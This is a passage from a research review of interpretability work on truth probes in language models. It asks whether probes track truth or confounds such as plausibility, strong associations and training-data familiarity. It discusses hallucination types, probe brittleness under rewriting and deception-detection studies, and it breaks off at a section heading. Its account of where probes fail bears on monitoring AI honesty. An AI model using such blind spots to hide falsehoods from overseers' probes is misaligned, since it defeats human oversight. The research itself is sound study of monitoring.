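Hu, Sosa and Ullman had found the same order in sentence probabilities during training. On average, probable events had the highest probabilities, followed by improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, so likelihood carries some information about the categories. But they found no substantial change with model size, whereas the vectors separated the categories better in larger models.

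If nonsense separates from ordinary events in a model's early layers, a truth probe trained there with absurd statements as its false examples could classify "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" as false without using any knowledge about zebras. It might then fail on a false statement that describes an ordinary event.

### Agreement with human judgements

People often disagree about whether an event is improbable or impossible, so Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict the share of people who would choose each answer. They scored each sentence with three vectors, each separating two neighbouring categories, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the shares from these scores. The table shows predictions for sentences about what someone is about to do, using Gemma-2-9B.

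| Event | People answering "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Across the datasets, the vectors generally gave better predictions than probability did, including predictions of which sentences divided opinion. The vectors had one advantage in this comparison, since they supplied three numbers per sentence and probability supplied only one. But they also did better than sets of three random directions and the three directions along which hidden states vary most.

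The vector between probable and improbable events correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was, and less with other properties. The vector between improbable and impossible events also correlated with how grammatical a sentence was, how much sense it made and how easy it was to imagine. The first vector is therefore a more specific measure of plausibility as a matter of degree.

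### Why matching on perplexity is not enough

These results imply that models represent something about plausibility that sentence probability does not capture. Choosing false statements with low perplexity, as Servedio and colleagues did, may remove many absurd ones, but it does not guarantee that the true and false statements are equally plausible. A probe could still separate them by plausibility.

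*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that a Mistral model often labelled factually incorrect statements as truthful if they seemed plausible or their author stated them confidently. This finding is about the model's answers, so it does not show what a probe on its hidden states would detect.

Measuring changes in a probe's score can reduce the problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined whether models trained to play characters from different eras defended those eras' beliefs more often when a probe scored the beliefs higher. A statement's plausibility could raise both its score and how often the models defended it, so the researchers repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each statement's score. This removes any constant contribution from plausibility, but not an increase that occurs because training makes the statement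 seem more plausible to the model.

### Comparing plausibility with truth

Lepori and colleagues did not compare their vectors with a truth direction, and most of their sentences would be poorly suited to that comparison. "Someone chilled a drink using snow" is almost certainly true, while "Someone chilled a drink using fire" is false. When such sentences are read literally, the ones describing possible events are true and the ones describing impossible events are false. Only the contrast between probable and improbable events varies plausibility while leaving truth mostly unchanged.

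*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), a related study, defines a plausible conclusion as one that is factually true, so it measures truth despite its title. It tests valid and invalid arguments with both true and false conclusions. For example, "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" validly imply that some dogs are cats, which is false. Qwen2.5-32B correctly identified every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61% of those with a false one. For invalid arguments, accuracy was 98% when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true.

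Bertolazzi and colleagues use "plausibility" for the direction that separates statements a model called true from those it called false. In two models, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 with the direction for validity, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are at right angles. Adding or subtracting either direction could also reverse the model's judgements on the other task. However, the false conclusions, such as "Some dogs are cats", were also implausible, so the "plausibility" direction could reflect truth, plausibility or both.

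In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3 4B. A linear probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. The coherent examples include "A square is drawn inside a circle", which is not a claim about a known fact. The result therefore shows that a probe can detect incoherence, but not whether it would also reject a coherent falsehood.

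### Plausible falsehoods and implausible truths

The test that would settle the matter crosses truth with plausibility. Suppose a truth probe trained on ordinary statements gives these average scores:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Implausible | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Truth raises the probe's score by 0.35 for plausible statements and 0.45 for implausible ones, an average effect T of 0.40. Plausibility raises it by 0.40 for true statements and 0.50 for false ones, an average effect P of 0.45. In a dataset containing only plausible truths and implausible falsehoods, the gap between true and false is T + P = 0.85, and the probe looks excellent. If the truths are implausible and the falsehoods plausible, the gap is T − P = −0.05, so the false statements score slightly higher.

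A researcher could use the same statements to compute a truth direction with plausibility held fixed and a plausibility direction with truth held fixed, then measure the angle between them. If the vector between probable and improbable events ranked the statements much as the truth probe did, the probe would probably be measuring plausibility.

Research on grammar provides a precedent for a simpler test. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to detect grammatical errors in plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones. Performance declined only slightly, whereas a probe that detected anything odd should have failed. The equivalent for truth would be to train a probe on plausible statements, both true and false, and test it on implausible ones.

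It is harder to find implausible truths than to write plausible falsehoods. The best-known implausible truths are famous because they are surprising, so a probe might identify them by their familiarity. The model may not have learned that obscure ones are true, in which case a low score would be weak evidence about the probe. Researchers would need surprising facts that the model has learned but that are not standard trivia.

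They would also need a measure of plausibility that doesn't depend on likelihood. Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) found in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* that log probabilities tracked plausibility better than models' answers to direct questions, but log probabilities are themselves a measure of likelihood. Newer models' answers are not dependable either. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), models often rated the same event differently when the prompt changed, and only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning was more than 80% consistent for both typical and atypical events.

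Human ratings are the obvious alternative, if the raters do not know whether the event happened. Replacing names with general descriptions would help hide this, but it can also change how plausible the event seems. In an example from *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a shoebox could plausibly hold a baby, but the claim is no longer plausible if "a person" replaces "a baby".

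## False answers that come from strong associations

Some false answers sound plausible because they have a real connection with the subject of the question. Barack Obama and Chicago, for example, often appear together in text. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model could use this association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They treat the first answer as correct, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught law in Chicago, so the example works only if "taught" replaces "studied". The second answer is false because he was born in Honolulu. If the model arrives at a true answer and a false one in the same way, a probe that detects this process will label both as true.

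### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Each layer of these models has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. By switching off parts of this computation and measuring the effect, they identified three steps:

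1. In the early layers, the feed-forward parts enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token with many facts about the subject.
2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the middle and upper layers, attention reads the matching attribute out of the subject's hidden state and copies it to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.

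To test the first step, they converted the hidden state at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In GPT-2's later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced that share by about 88%.

Blocking attention between the last token and the subject provided evidence for the third step. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the model's answer first, and blocking the subject reduced this share to 30%.

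### Why a wrong attribute can take the same route

The hidden state at "Obama" is the same whether the sentence continues with "taught in" or "was born in", because it depends only on that token and earlier ones. An enriched state may therefore contain both Chicago and Honolulu, and the model has to select between them later.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B makes this selection by adding up separate contributions. Some attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, read mainly from the subject and extract the same attributes regardless of the relation. For example, one such head still raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads read from both and tend to favour the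 correct attribute. The feed-forward parts also raise the scores of answers that fit the relation.

The invented scores below show how a wrong answer could win.

| Possible next word | From the subject | From the relation | Extra from mixed heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Honolulu | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| president | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Chicago has the highest score, 7, because it fits the relation and has a strong link to the subject. Honolulu, the correct answer, scores 6. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so Chicago is about 2.7 times as probable as Honolulu. If the mixed heads added 3 to Honolulu's score instead of 1, Honolulu would score 8 and rank above Chicago.

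This extends the mechanism beyond the data, because Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts where the correct attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested whether errors arise this way. They ran Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". Obama's birthplace therefore illustrates their hypothesis but was not one of their test cases.

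For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities P and the new ones Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change and, with this logarithm, at most 1. Suppose a model has only two possible answers. If blocking the subject changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53. If they change from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.8, it is 0.01.

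Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. An error above it is an associated error (an "associated hallucination" in their terms), because the answer depends heavily on what the model has learned about the subject. An error below it is unassociated, as in their example of a model with no information about a woman called Brenda Johnston that gives Portland as her birthplace.

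| Answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's mistakes and 14% of Mistral's.

### Detecting the two kinds of error

The researchers then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. Three were probes, which read the hidden states at the subject, the attention from the last token to the subject, or the hidden state at the last token. Of the other two, one used only the answer's probability and the other used only the subject's popularity. The table gives the average AUROC over five random splits.

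| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, detection scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on associated errors and from 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated ones. Checking whether five sampled answers agreed scored 0.62 and 0.84, respectively. A model with a strong wrong association tends to repeat the same wrong answer, so consistency is a poor indicator of truth in these cases.

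An overall score can hide this weakness. The AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs on each kind, weighted by how common they are. A detector that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.5 on associated ones would therefore score

0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.86

on Llama's natural mixture, despite being unable to recognise an associated error.

The associated errors also come close to forming a matched dataset. Answer probability and subject popularity identify them no better than chance, so neither alone can explain why the last-token probe scored 0.69 on Llama (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). The probe must have used other information, though not necessarily truth. For example, every associated error lies above the average divergence, while some correct answers must fall below it, so unusually heavy dependence on the subject could be a weak sign of error in this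 dataset.

The wording of the conclusion changed between versions. The first version, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (October 2025), concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their internal states. The version Cheang and colleagues published in July 2026 argues that these states mainly reflect recall of learned associations. The later claim fits the score of 0.69 better.

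### Popular subjects and refusal training

Unassociated errors are most common for obscure people, about whom the model has learned little. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views, a stand-in for how often a person appeared in the training text. These are Llama's results for the least and most popular groups.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
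|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popularity predicts errors well overall, since the error rate falls from 95% to 48%. But the share of errors that are associated rises from about 1% to 29%. Fame makes a recalled answer of some kind more likely, and the recalled answer may be wrong. A probe that detects how much the model has learned about a subject will therefore seem to detect truth on a dataset with many obscure people, and do less well on famous ones. (This concerns the frequency of the subject's name. The frequency of whole statements is a separate confound.)

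The researchers also trained Llama to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. The training data paired 1,000 errors with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. When trained on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that had previously led to errors of that kind, compared with only 33% when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

Training on unassociated errors carried over poorly to associated ones. The resulting model refused 28% of questions with associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. These similar rates support the idea that the two groups are hard for the model to distinguish. The 33% is weaker evidence because the training was light. It made one pass through the examples and updated only a small set of added parameters. More training might have produced a better separation.

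### How much the sorting method determines the result

Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the subject, so, as they acknowledge, strong attention effects are expected in this group. To address this circularity, they intervened separately on the hidden states at the subject's tokens and at the last token. Both interventions changed the output substantially for correct answers and associated errors, but less for unassociated errors.

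These checks are less independent of the labels than they appear. The researchers sorted the errors by blocking attention from the subject to the last token. Corrupting the subject's hidden states disrupts the same route, because those states can influence the last token only through attention. Changing the last token's state avoids this problem. But the model makes confident predictions for both correct answers and associated errors, and confident predictions can change more when disrupted, so the similar effects could partly reflect confidence.

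At layer 25 of Llama, correct answers and associated errors overlap almost completely in a two-dimensional plot of the last token's hidden states. Their silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.002, compared with 0.397 for correct answers and unassociated errors.

A truth direction can exist even when the groups overlap in this way. Suppose two groups vary independently along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and their averages differ by 3 along only one. A typical distance between two members of the same group is √200, or 14.1, and between members of different groups √209, or 14.5. The silhouette coefficient is only about 0.02, yet a probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.98. The trained probes' modest scores are therefore better evidence for Cheang and colleagues' conclusion than the plots are.

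### Does the model have the correct fact?

A low score on associated errors has two possible explanations. The model may have learned the correct fact but given a different answer because a stronger association supports it, in which case a truth probe could detect the error. Or the model may have learned only the wrong answer, in which case even a probe that read the model's information perfectly would label the error true. Cheang and colleagues did not separate these cases.

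*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used ScientistQA, a set of questions that describe a scientist and ask which of two candidates fits. The researchers also asked separately about the facts needed to rule out the wrong candidate and accept the right one. One Claude model, tested as Claude-low, answered both of these questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors, so most of its mistakes did not come from missing facts.

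Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, examined the associations behind such errors. They describe a question about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, although Clapton had played with the All-Stars. Both men are connected to Warner Bros., but the model may link the label more strongly to Clapton.

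On ScientistQA, strong associations were about equally common in right and wrong answers. When the model described each candidate freely, a key phrase from the question appeared more often for one than for the other, by an average of 34 percentage points in questions it got wrong and 32 in questions it got right. Associations conflicted more often in the questions it got wrong, where the two phrases in 19.3% of pairs pushed the model towards different candidates, compared with 13.7% in the questions it got right.

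Tong and colleagues used this to build a detector. It removes the phrase with the greatest influence on the answer and measures how the model's preferences change. Removing a phrase that led to a wrong answer often makes the correct answer the model's top choice, while removing one that supported a right answer tends to leave the model with no clear preference. On questions where separate tests showed that Llama-3.1-8B knew the relevant facts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.671 for a classifier of the type Azaria and Mitchell introduced.

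That score is close to the 0.69 of Cheang and colleagues' best probe, even though this model had the facts. Missing knowledge therefore cannot fully explain why probes are weak on associated errors. The removal method had the advantages of running the model many times per question and comparing two known candidates. Still, its success shows that the model's responses to altered questions contain information about correctness that the classifier did not find in the hidden states. A better probe might find it there.

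### A model's own answers and statements supplied to it

Cheang and colleagues probed hidden states just before the model answered, whereas many truth probes read a complete statement that someone else has written. A probe at the end of "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" can use the stated city, but a probe at the end of "Barack Obama was born in the city of" can use only what the model has computed so far. Cheang and colleagues also used the last token's state from the final layer, while truth probes often work best in the middle layers.

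A probe's score also depends on which false statements are used to test it. Suppose a model wrongly recalls Chicago as Obama's birthplace, and a probe checks whether a stated city matches the recalled one. The probe will accept Chicago and reject Honolulu. If the false statements in a dataset use randomly chosen cities, Chicago will rarely come up, so this mistake will hardly affect the score. But in a set of the model's own answers, every false answer is one the model preferred to the truth. Cheang and colleagues' results therefore don't imply that probes fail on ordinary true and false statements.

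Supplied statements also change which property can pass for truth. If each person appears in one true and one false statement, the amount the model knows about that person is the same in both and cannot separate them. The strength of the link between the person and the stated attribute still can. Reusing each attribute in two relations would control for this:

| | Ulm | Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein was born in … | True | False |
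| Albert Einstein died in … | False | True |

Each city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a probe that measured only how closely Einstein is linked to each city would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however strong either link was.

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect claims in summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions that the source text in the prompt did not support. The probes worked well on the kind of data they were trained on, but those trained on errors the researchers had introduced by editing generalised poorly to errors that Llama-2-13B had made. The finding may not carry over to facts recalled from training, because the tasks only tested whether the prompt supported a claim.

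The strongest evidence against a purely recall-based account comes from Gekhman and colleagues. Their probe ranked candidate answers, most of them generated by the model, more accurately than the model's output probabilities did. Because the probe compared answers to the same question, the amount of information the model had about the subject could not by itself explain the ranking.

The probe still often ranked a model's wrong answers first. When the researchers made sure that every list contained a correct answer, the probe's first choice was right for only 32% of the questions on average. The questions were hard, and the models' ordinary answers were right only 21% of the time, so in many cases the models may not have learned the fact.

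## Familiar wording and frequency in the training data

Some statements appear thousands of times in a language model's training data and others never appear, and the true ones tend to be more familiar to the model. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) estimated familiarity from token probabilities in 21 models. On average, true statements scored as more familiar than false ones, and both scored as more familiar than statements about invented things. A truth probe could therefore be detecting familiarity. Familiarity could also determine whether the hidden states contain a truth signal that a probe can read.

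### Measuring familiarity

Researchers usually use perplexity as a proxy for how familiar a text is from the training data, because they can compute it for any open model. They assume that text is predictable to a model if the training data contained similar text. For the few models whose developers publish the training data, such as the OLMo models and their corpus Dolma, researchers can measure frequency more directly by using a search index to count exactly how many times a sequence of tokens occurs in the corpus.

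Few test statements occur word for word in a corpus, so Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, counted shorter sequences of six tokens (6-grams). For a statement with m such sequences g₁ to gₘ, where c(g) is the number of times g occurs in the corpus, the score is

log[(c(g₁) + … + c(gₘ)) / m]

If a statement has three 6-grams with counts of 0, 20 and 100, the average is 40 and its natural logarithm is about 3.7. Changing one token alters up to six 6-grams, so a single typo can remove most of the matches. One very common phrase can also dominate the average.

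A sentence's perplexity can be a poor guide to how often it appears in the training data. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, ran 747 sentences from six novels through an OLMo-2 and a Pythia model of similar size. The two models had different training corpora, so the same sentence could be common in one and rare in the other. Sentences were only slightly more predictable for the model whose corpus contained them more often, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between the difference in counts and the difference in loss. Exposure was clearly detectable only in famous lines with roughly a thousand copies or more. These lines are famous in both corpora, so their fame cannot be separated from their frequency.

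Nik Khah also replaced one word in some of the sentences with a near-synonym. The original sentence was more predictable in over 90% of pairs, by about the same margin whether it had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times. The model gave the author's word a higher probability because it fitted the sentence better. A true statement could likewise have a lower perplexity than its false counterpart even if neither was in the training data.

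### Rewriting statements to make them unfamiliar

Haller and colleagues tested what happens to truth probes as text becomes less familiar. They used ten models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets: Azaria and Mitchell's true/false statements, TruthfulQA, the science questions of OpenBookQA, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. For the last three, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers. They then rewrote the text in several ways:

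- typos, with one to five random character changes
- stray punctuation, inserted every 25 characters at the mildest setting and every 5 at the strongest
- negation
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

They trained a linear and a non-linear probe on the last token's hidden state. Their third method was to show the model six examples, ask it whether the statement was correct, and compare the probabilities of its two possible answers. They analysed more than 2,000 probes. Because they trained new probes for each rewritten dataset, a low score means that a new probe of the same type, at the layer that had worked best for the original text, could not separate the rewritten statements well, and not simply that a probe trained on clean text failed to transfer.

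On the original true/false statements, all three methods had AUROCs of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores fell as the average perplexity of the rewritten datasets rose. The table gives the slope for each method, where a more negative number means a steeper fall.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false statements | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
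| TruthfulQA | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The paper's main text swaps the first two slopes, giving −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one. It also calls the slopes standardized, but with a single predictor a fully standardized slope equals the correlation and cannot be below −1. The slopes must therefore be on some other scale, so they are better for rough comparisons than for calculating how many points AUROC drops for a given change.

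The decline was at least as steep for MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. With the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for all questions. When the researchers asked the model, the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59.

Haller and colleagues also checked perplexity against 6-gram counts in Dolma, using OLMo 7B. The two had a correlation of −0.69 across 12 versions of the true/false dataset. AUROC rose with the 6-gram count, with a slope of 0.91 for the non-linear probe and 0.36 for asking the model, so the main result does not depend on using perplexity. The correlation is much stronger than the one Nik Khah found, probably because typos and stray punctuation make text harder to predict and leave fewer matching 6-grams. Perplexity may be good enough to rank damaged versions of a dataset even if it is a poor guide to how often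 a model has seen an ordinary sentence.

### Larger models and different subjects

Scale had opposite effects on the probes and on the model's own answers. These are the results for the true/false statements:

| Model | AUROC before rewriting | Linear slope | Non-linear slope | Slope when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
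| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The researchers left out the 1B model because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. The evidence that scale makes probes less robust comes mainly from the 70B model, since the 3B and 8B models hardly differ. Part of the apparent effect may also come from measuring robustness as a slope, the drop in AUROC per unit of added perplexity. Suppose the same typos reduce AUROC by 0.20 in two models, but raise perplexity by 100 in the smaller one and by only 50 in the larger one. The slope is then twice as steep for the larger model, even though AUROC fell equally in both.

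Gemma 3 had the smallest declines, with slopes for non-linear probes of −0.07 on the 4B model and −0.17 on the 12B model. Gemma's linear probes had slopes of 0.00 on three datasets, with standard errors that also rounded to zero, but this may not indicate robustness, because probes that never rose above chance would give the same result.

Robustness also varied by subject. The figures below are for the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B.

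| MMLU subject | AUROC before rewriting | Slope | Perplexity | Log 6-gram count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 0.91 | −0.79 | 15.4 | 6.2 |
| Sociology | 0.80 | −0.57 | 16.0 | 6.5 |
| Electrical engineering | 0.64 | −0.20 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
| Virology | 0.59 | −0.05 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| High school world history | 0.83 | −2.04 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Professional medicine | 0.77 | −2.25 | 5.0 | 10.2 |

The two subjects with the most familiar wording have the steepest slopes. If familiar subjects were more robust, those with low perplexity and high counts would have flatter slopes. Haller and colleagues conclude that a subject's coverage in the training data does not explain its robustness, and that adding more data may not help much.

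That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements, which cover the wording of the exam questions, not how much of the training data is about sociology or medicine. The world history questions are also more than ten times as long as the sociology ones, and long passages tend to have lower perplexity because the model has more context to predict from. Virology has the flattest slope in the table, but its probe performed barely above chance to begin with.

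### A limit on the probe or a rival to truth

A probe may fail on unfamiliar text because it detects truth from a signal that is present only when the text is familiar, which makes familiarity a limiting condition. If the probe's score instead measures familiarity itself, familiarity is a confound. The two possibilities predict different scores for familiar falsehoods and unfamiliar truths, shown here with invented averages.

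| What the probe detects | Familiar truths | Familiar falsehoods | Unfamiliar truths | Unfamiliar falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Truth, but only in familiar text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truth in any text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Comparing unfamiliar truths with familiar falsehoods should give an AUROC near 0 if the probe detects familiarity and near 1 in the other two cases. This assumes that a probe with no truth signal gives a neutral score. A real probe might label all unfamiliar statements false, which would lower the scores of unfamiliar truths towards those of familiar falsehoods. Comparing truths and falsehoods that are equally familiar avoids this problem. A familiarity probe would then have an AUROC of 0.5 at every level of familiarity, while a truth probe limited by familiarity would separate truths from falsehoods well when the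 statements are familiar and perform at chance when they are unfamiliar.

The decline that Haller and colleagues found is consistent with either explanation. Each point in their analysis is the average perplexity of a whole dataset, including both true and false statements. A probe that detects only familiarity could decline in the same way. Suppose that true statements are more familiar than false ones by two standard deviations, which gives such a probe an AUROC of 0.92. If random typos double the standard deviation, its AUROC falls to 0.76.

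Negated translations come closer to testing whether probes track familiar wording instead of truth, because familiar word pairs, such as "gato" and "cat", appear in the false statements. Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probes, trained on plain and negated city statements, labelled 96% of the negated translations correctly in LLaMA-2-13B and 99% in the 70B model. Familiarity of the word pair is therefore not a plausible explanation for these probes' accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words of the same training statements was 50% accurate on that test, so wording carried over from the training set does not explain the result either. The test is weaker evidence about the familiarity of whole sentences, since few texts contain a negated translation, whether true or false.

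### Damaged text and damaged meaning

The rewriting not only makes the wording unfamiliar but also adds typos and stray punctuation that make the text harder to understand. A model cannot classify a statement as true or false if it cannot identify the element or city mentioned. A random typo can also change Ta (tantalum) to Tb (terbium), making a true statement false while it is still labeled true. If this happened to a share e of the originally true statements and no false statement became true, a perfect probe that gave all statements that are actually true one score and all false ones a lower score would have an AUROC of 1 − e/2. Even if one true statement in ten became false, the AUROC would fall only to 0.95, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a large drop.

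Loss of comprehension is harder to rule out. The subset of correctly answered MMLU questions can't rule it out, because the model answered them before they were rewritten. The differences between subjects also lend the objection some support. Marketing questions have three times the perplexity of professional medicine questions, yet the probe separates true from false answers better in marketing. This comparison is rough because the subjects differ in difficulty, but naturally unusual wording does not seem to harm the probe as much as wording damaged by rewriting.

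The effect also depended on the type of rewriting. Scores fell as perplexity rose for typos, punctuation and Yoda word order. The Yoda versions are the best evidence against the objection, because they keep the words and mainly change their order. Negation hardly changed perplexity or the scores of either trained probe, but it lowered the score when the researchers asked the model. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. Translation errors could be responsible, or the models may represent truth less clearly in French and Spanish. Perplexity is also hard to compare between languages, because it is an average per token and a tokenizer may split French words into more pieces.

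Paraphrases would be a better test, since they can be unfamiliar and still easy to understand. Haller and colleagues considered them, but found it difficult to automate paraphrases that kept the meaning and were unusual enough. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original TruthfulQA questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 after changes of vocabulary or sentence structure, or translation into another language and back. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on wrong answers, and they did not fit a new direction to the paraphrases. This direction depended on the original phrasing, but another might have worked. Both studies could have used a second probe for something simple, such as the subject of the statement, as a control. If that probe still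 worked on the rewritten text and the truth probe did not, poor comprehension would be a less likely cause.

### Facts that appear often

Frequency affects both how a model handles wording and which facts it can recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that an OLMo model recalled it correctly. The number of times an entity is mentioned under any name seems to matter more than the number of times the exact name in the question appears. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), Pythia-12B's accuracy rose with both counts but was more strongly related to the first.

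Frequency also affects whether a linear method can read out a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a single linear function from the subject's hidden state to the state from which the model predicts the answer. They used the function to edit the subject's state and checked whether the model gave the answer that belonged to a different subject. The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in training. It was consistently above 90% once the average subject-answer pair had appeared about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

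A model can recall a fact without meeting this standard. OLMo-7B named the constellation of a star correctly 84% of the time, but the linear edits succeeded in only 44% of cases. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. If truth behaves like these relations, a linear probe could fail on rare facts that the model has learned. Merullo and colleagues did not train truth probes, so this remains an analogy.

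He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found that OLMo2-32B can recognise the same fact more easily in one order than in the other. They asked the model whether one person was married to another, pairing someone with more than 100,000 mentions in Dolma with someone with at most 1,000. The model accepted 70.9% of these true claims when the better-known person came first and 45.0% when the order was reversed. When both people were well known, the order made no significant difference (66.6% and 67.3%).

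He et al. tested only true claims, so they cannot tell whether starting with the famous name helps the model recall the marriage or merely makes it more likely to answer "yes". If it helps recall, the model should also be better at rejecting a false spouse. If it only makes "yes" more likely, the model should accept more false spouses.

### A familiarity probe that predicts correct answers

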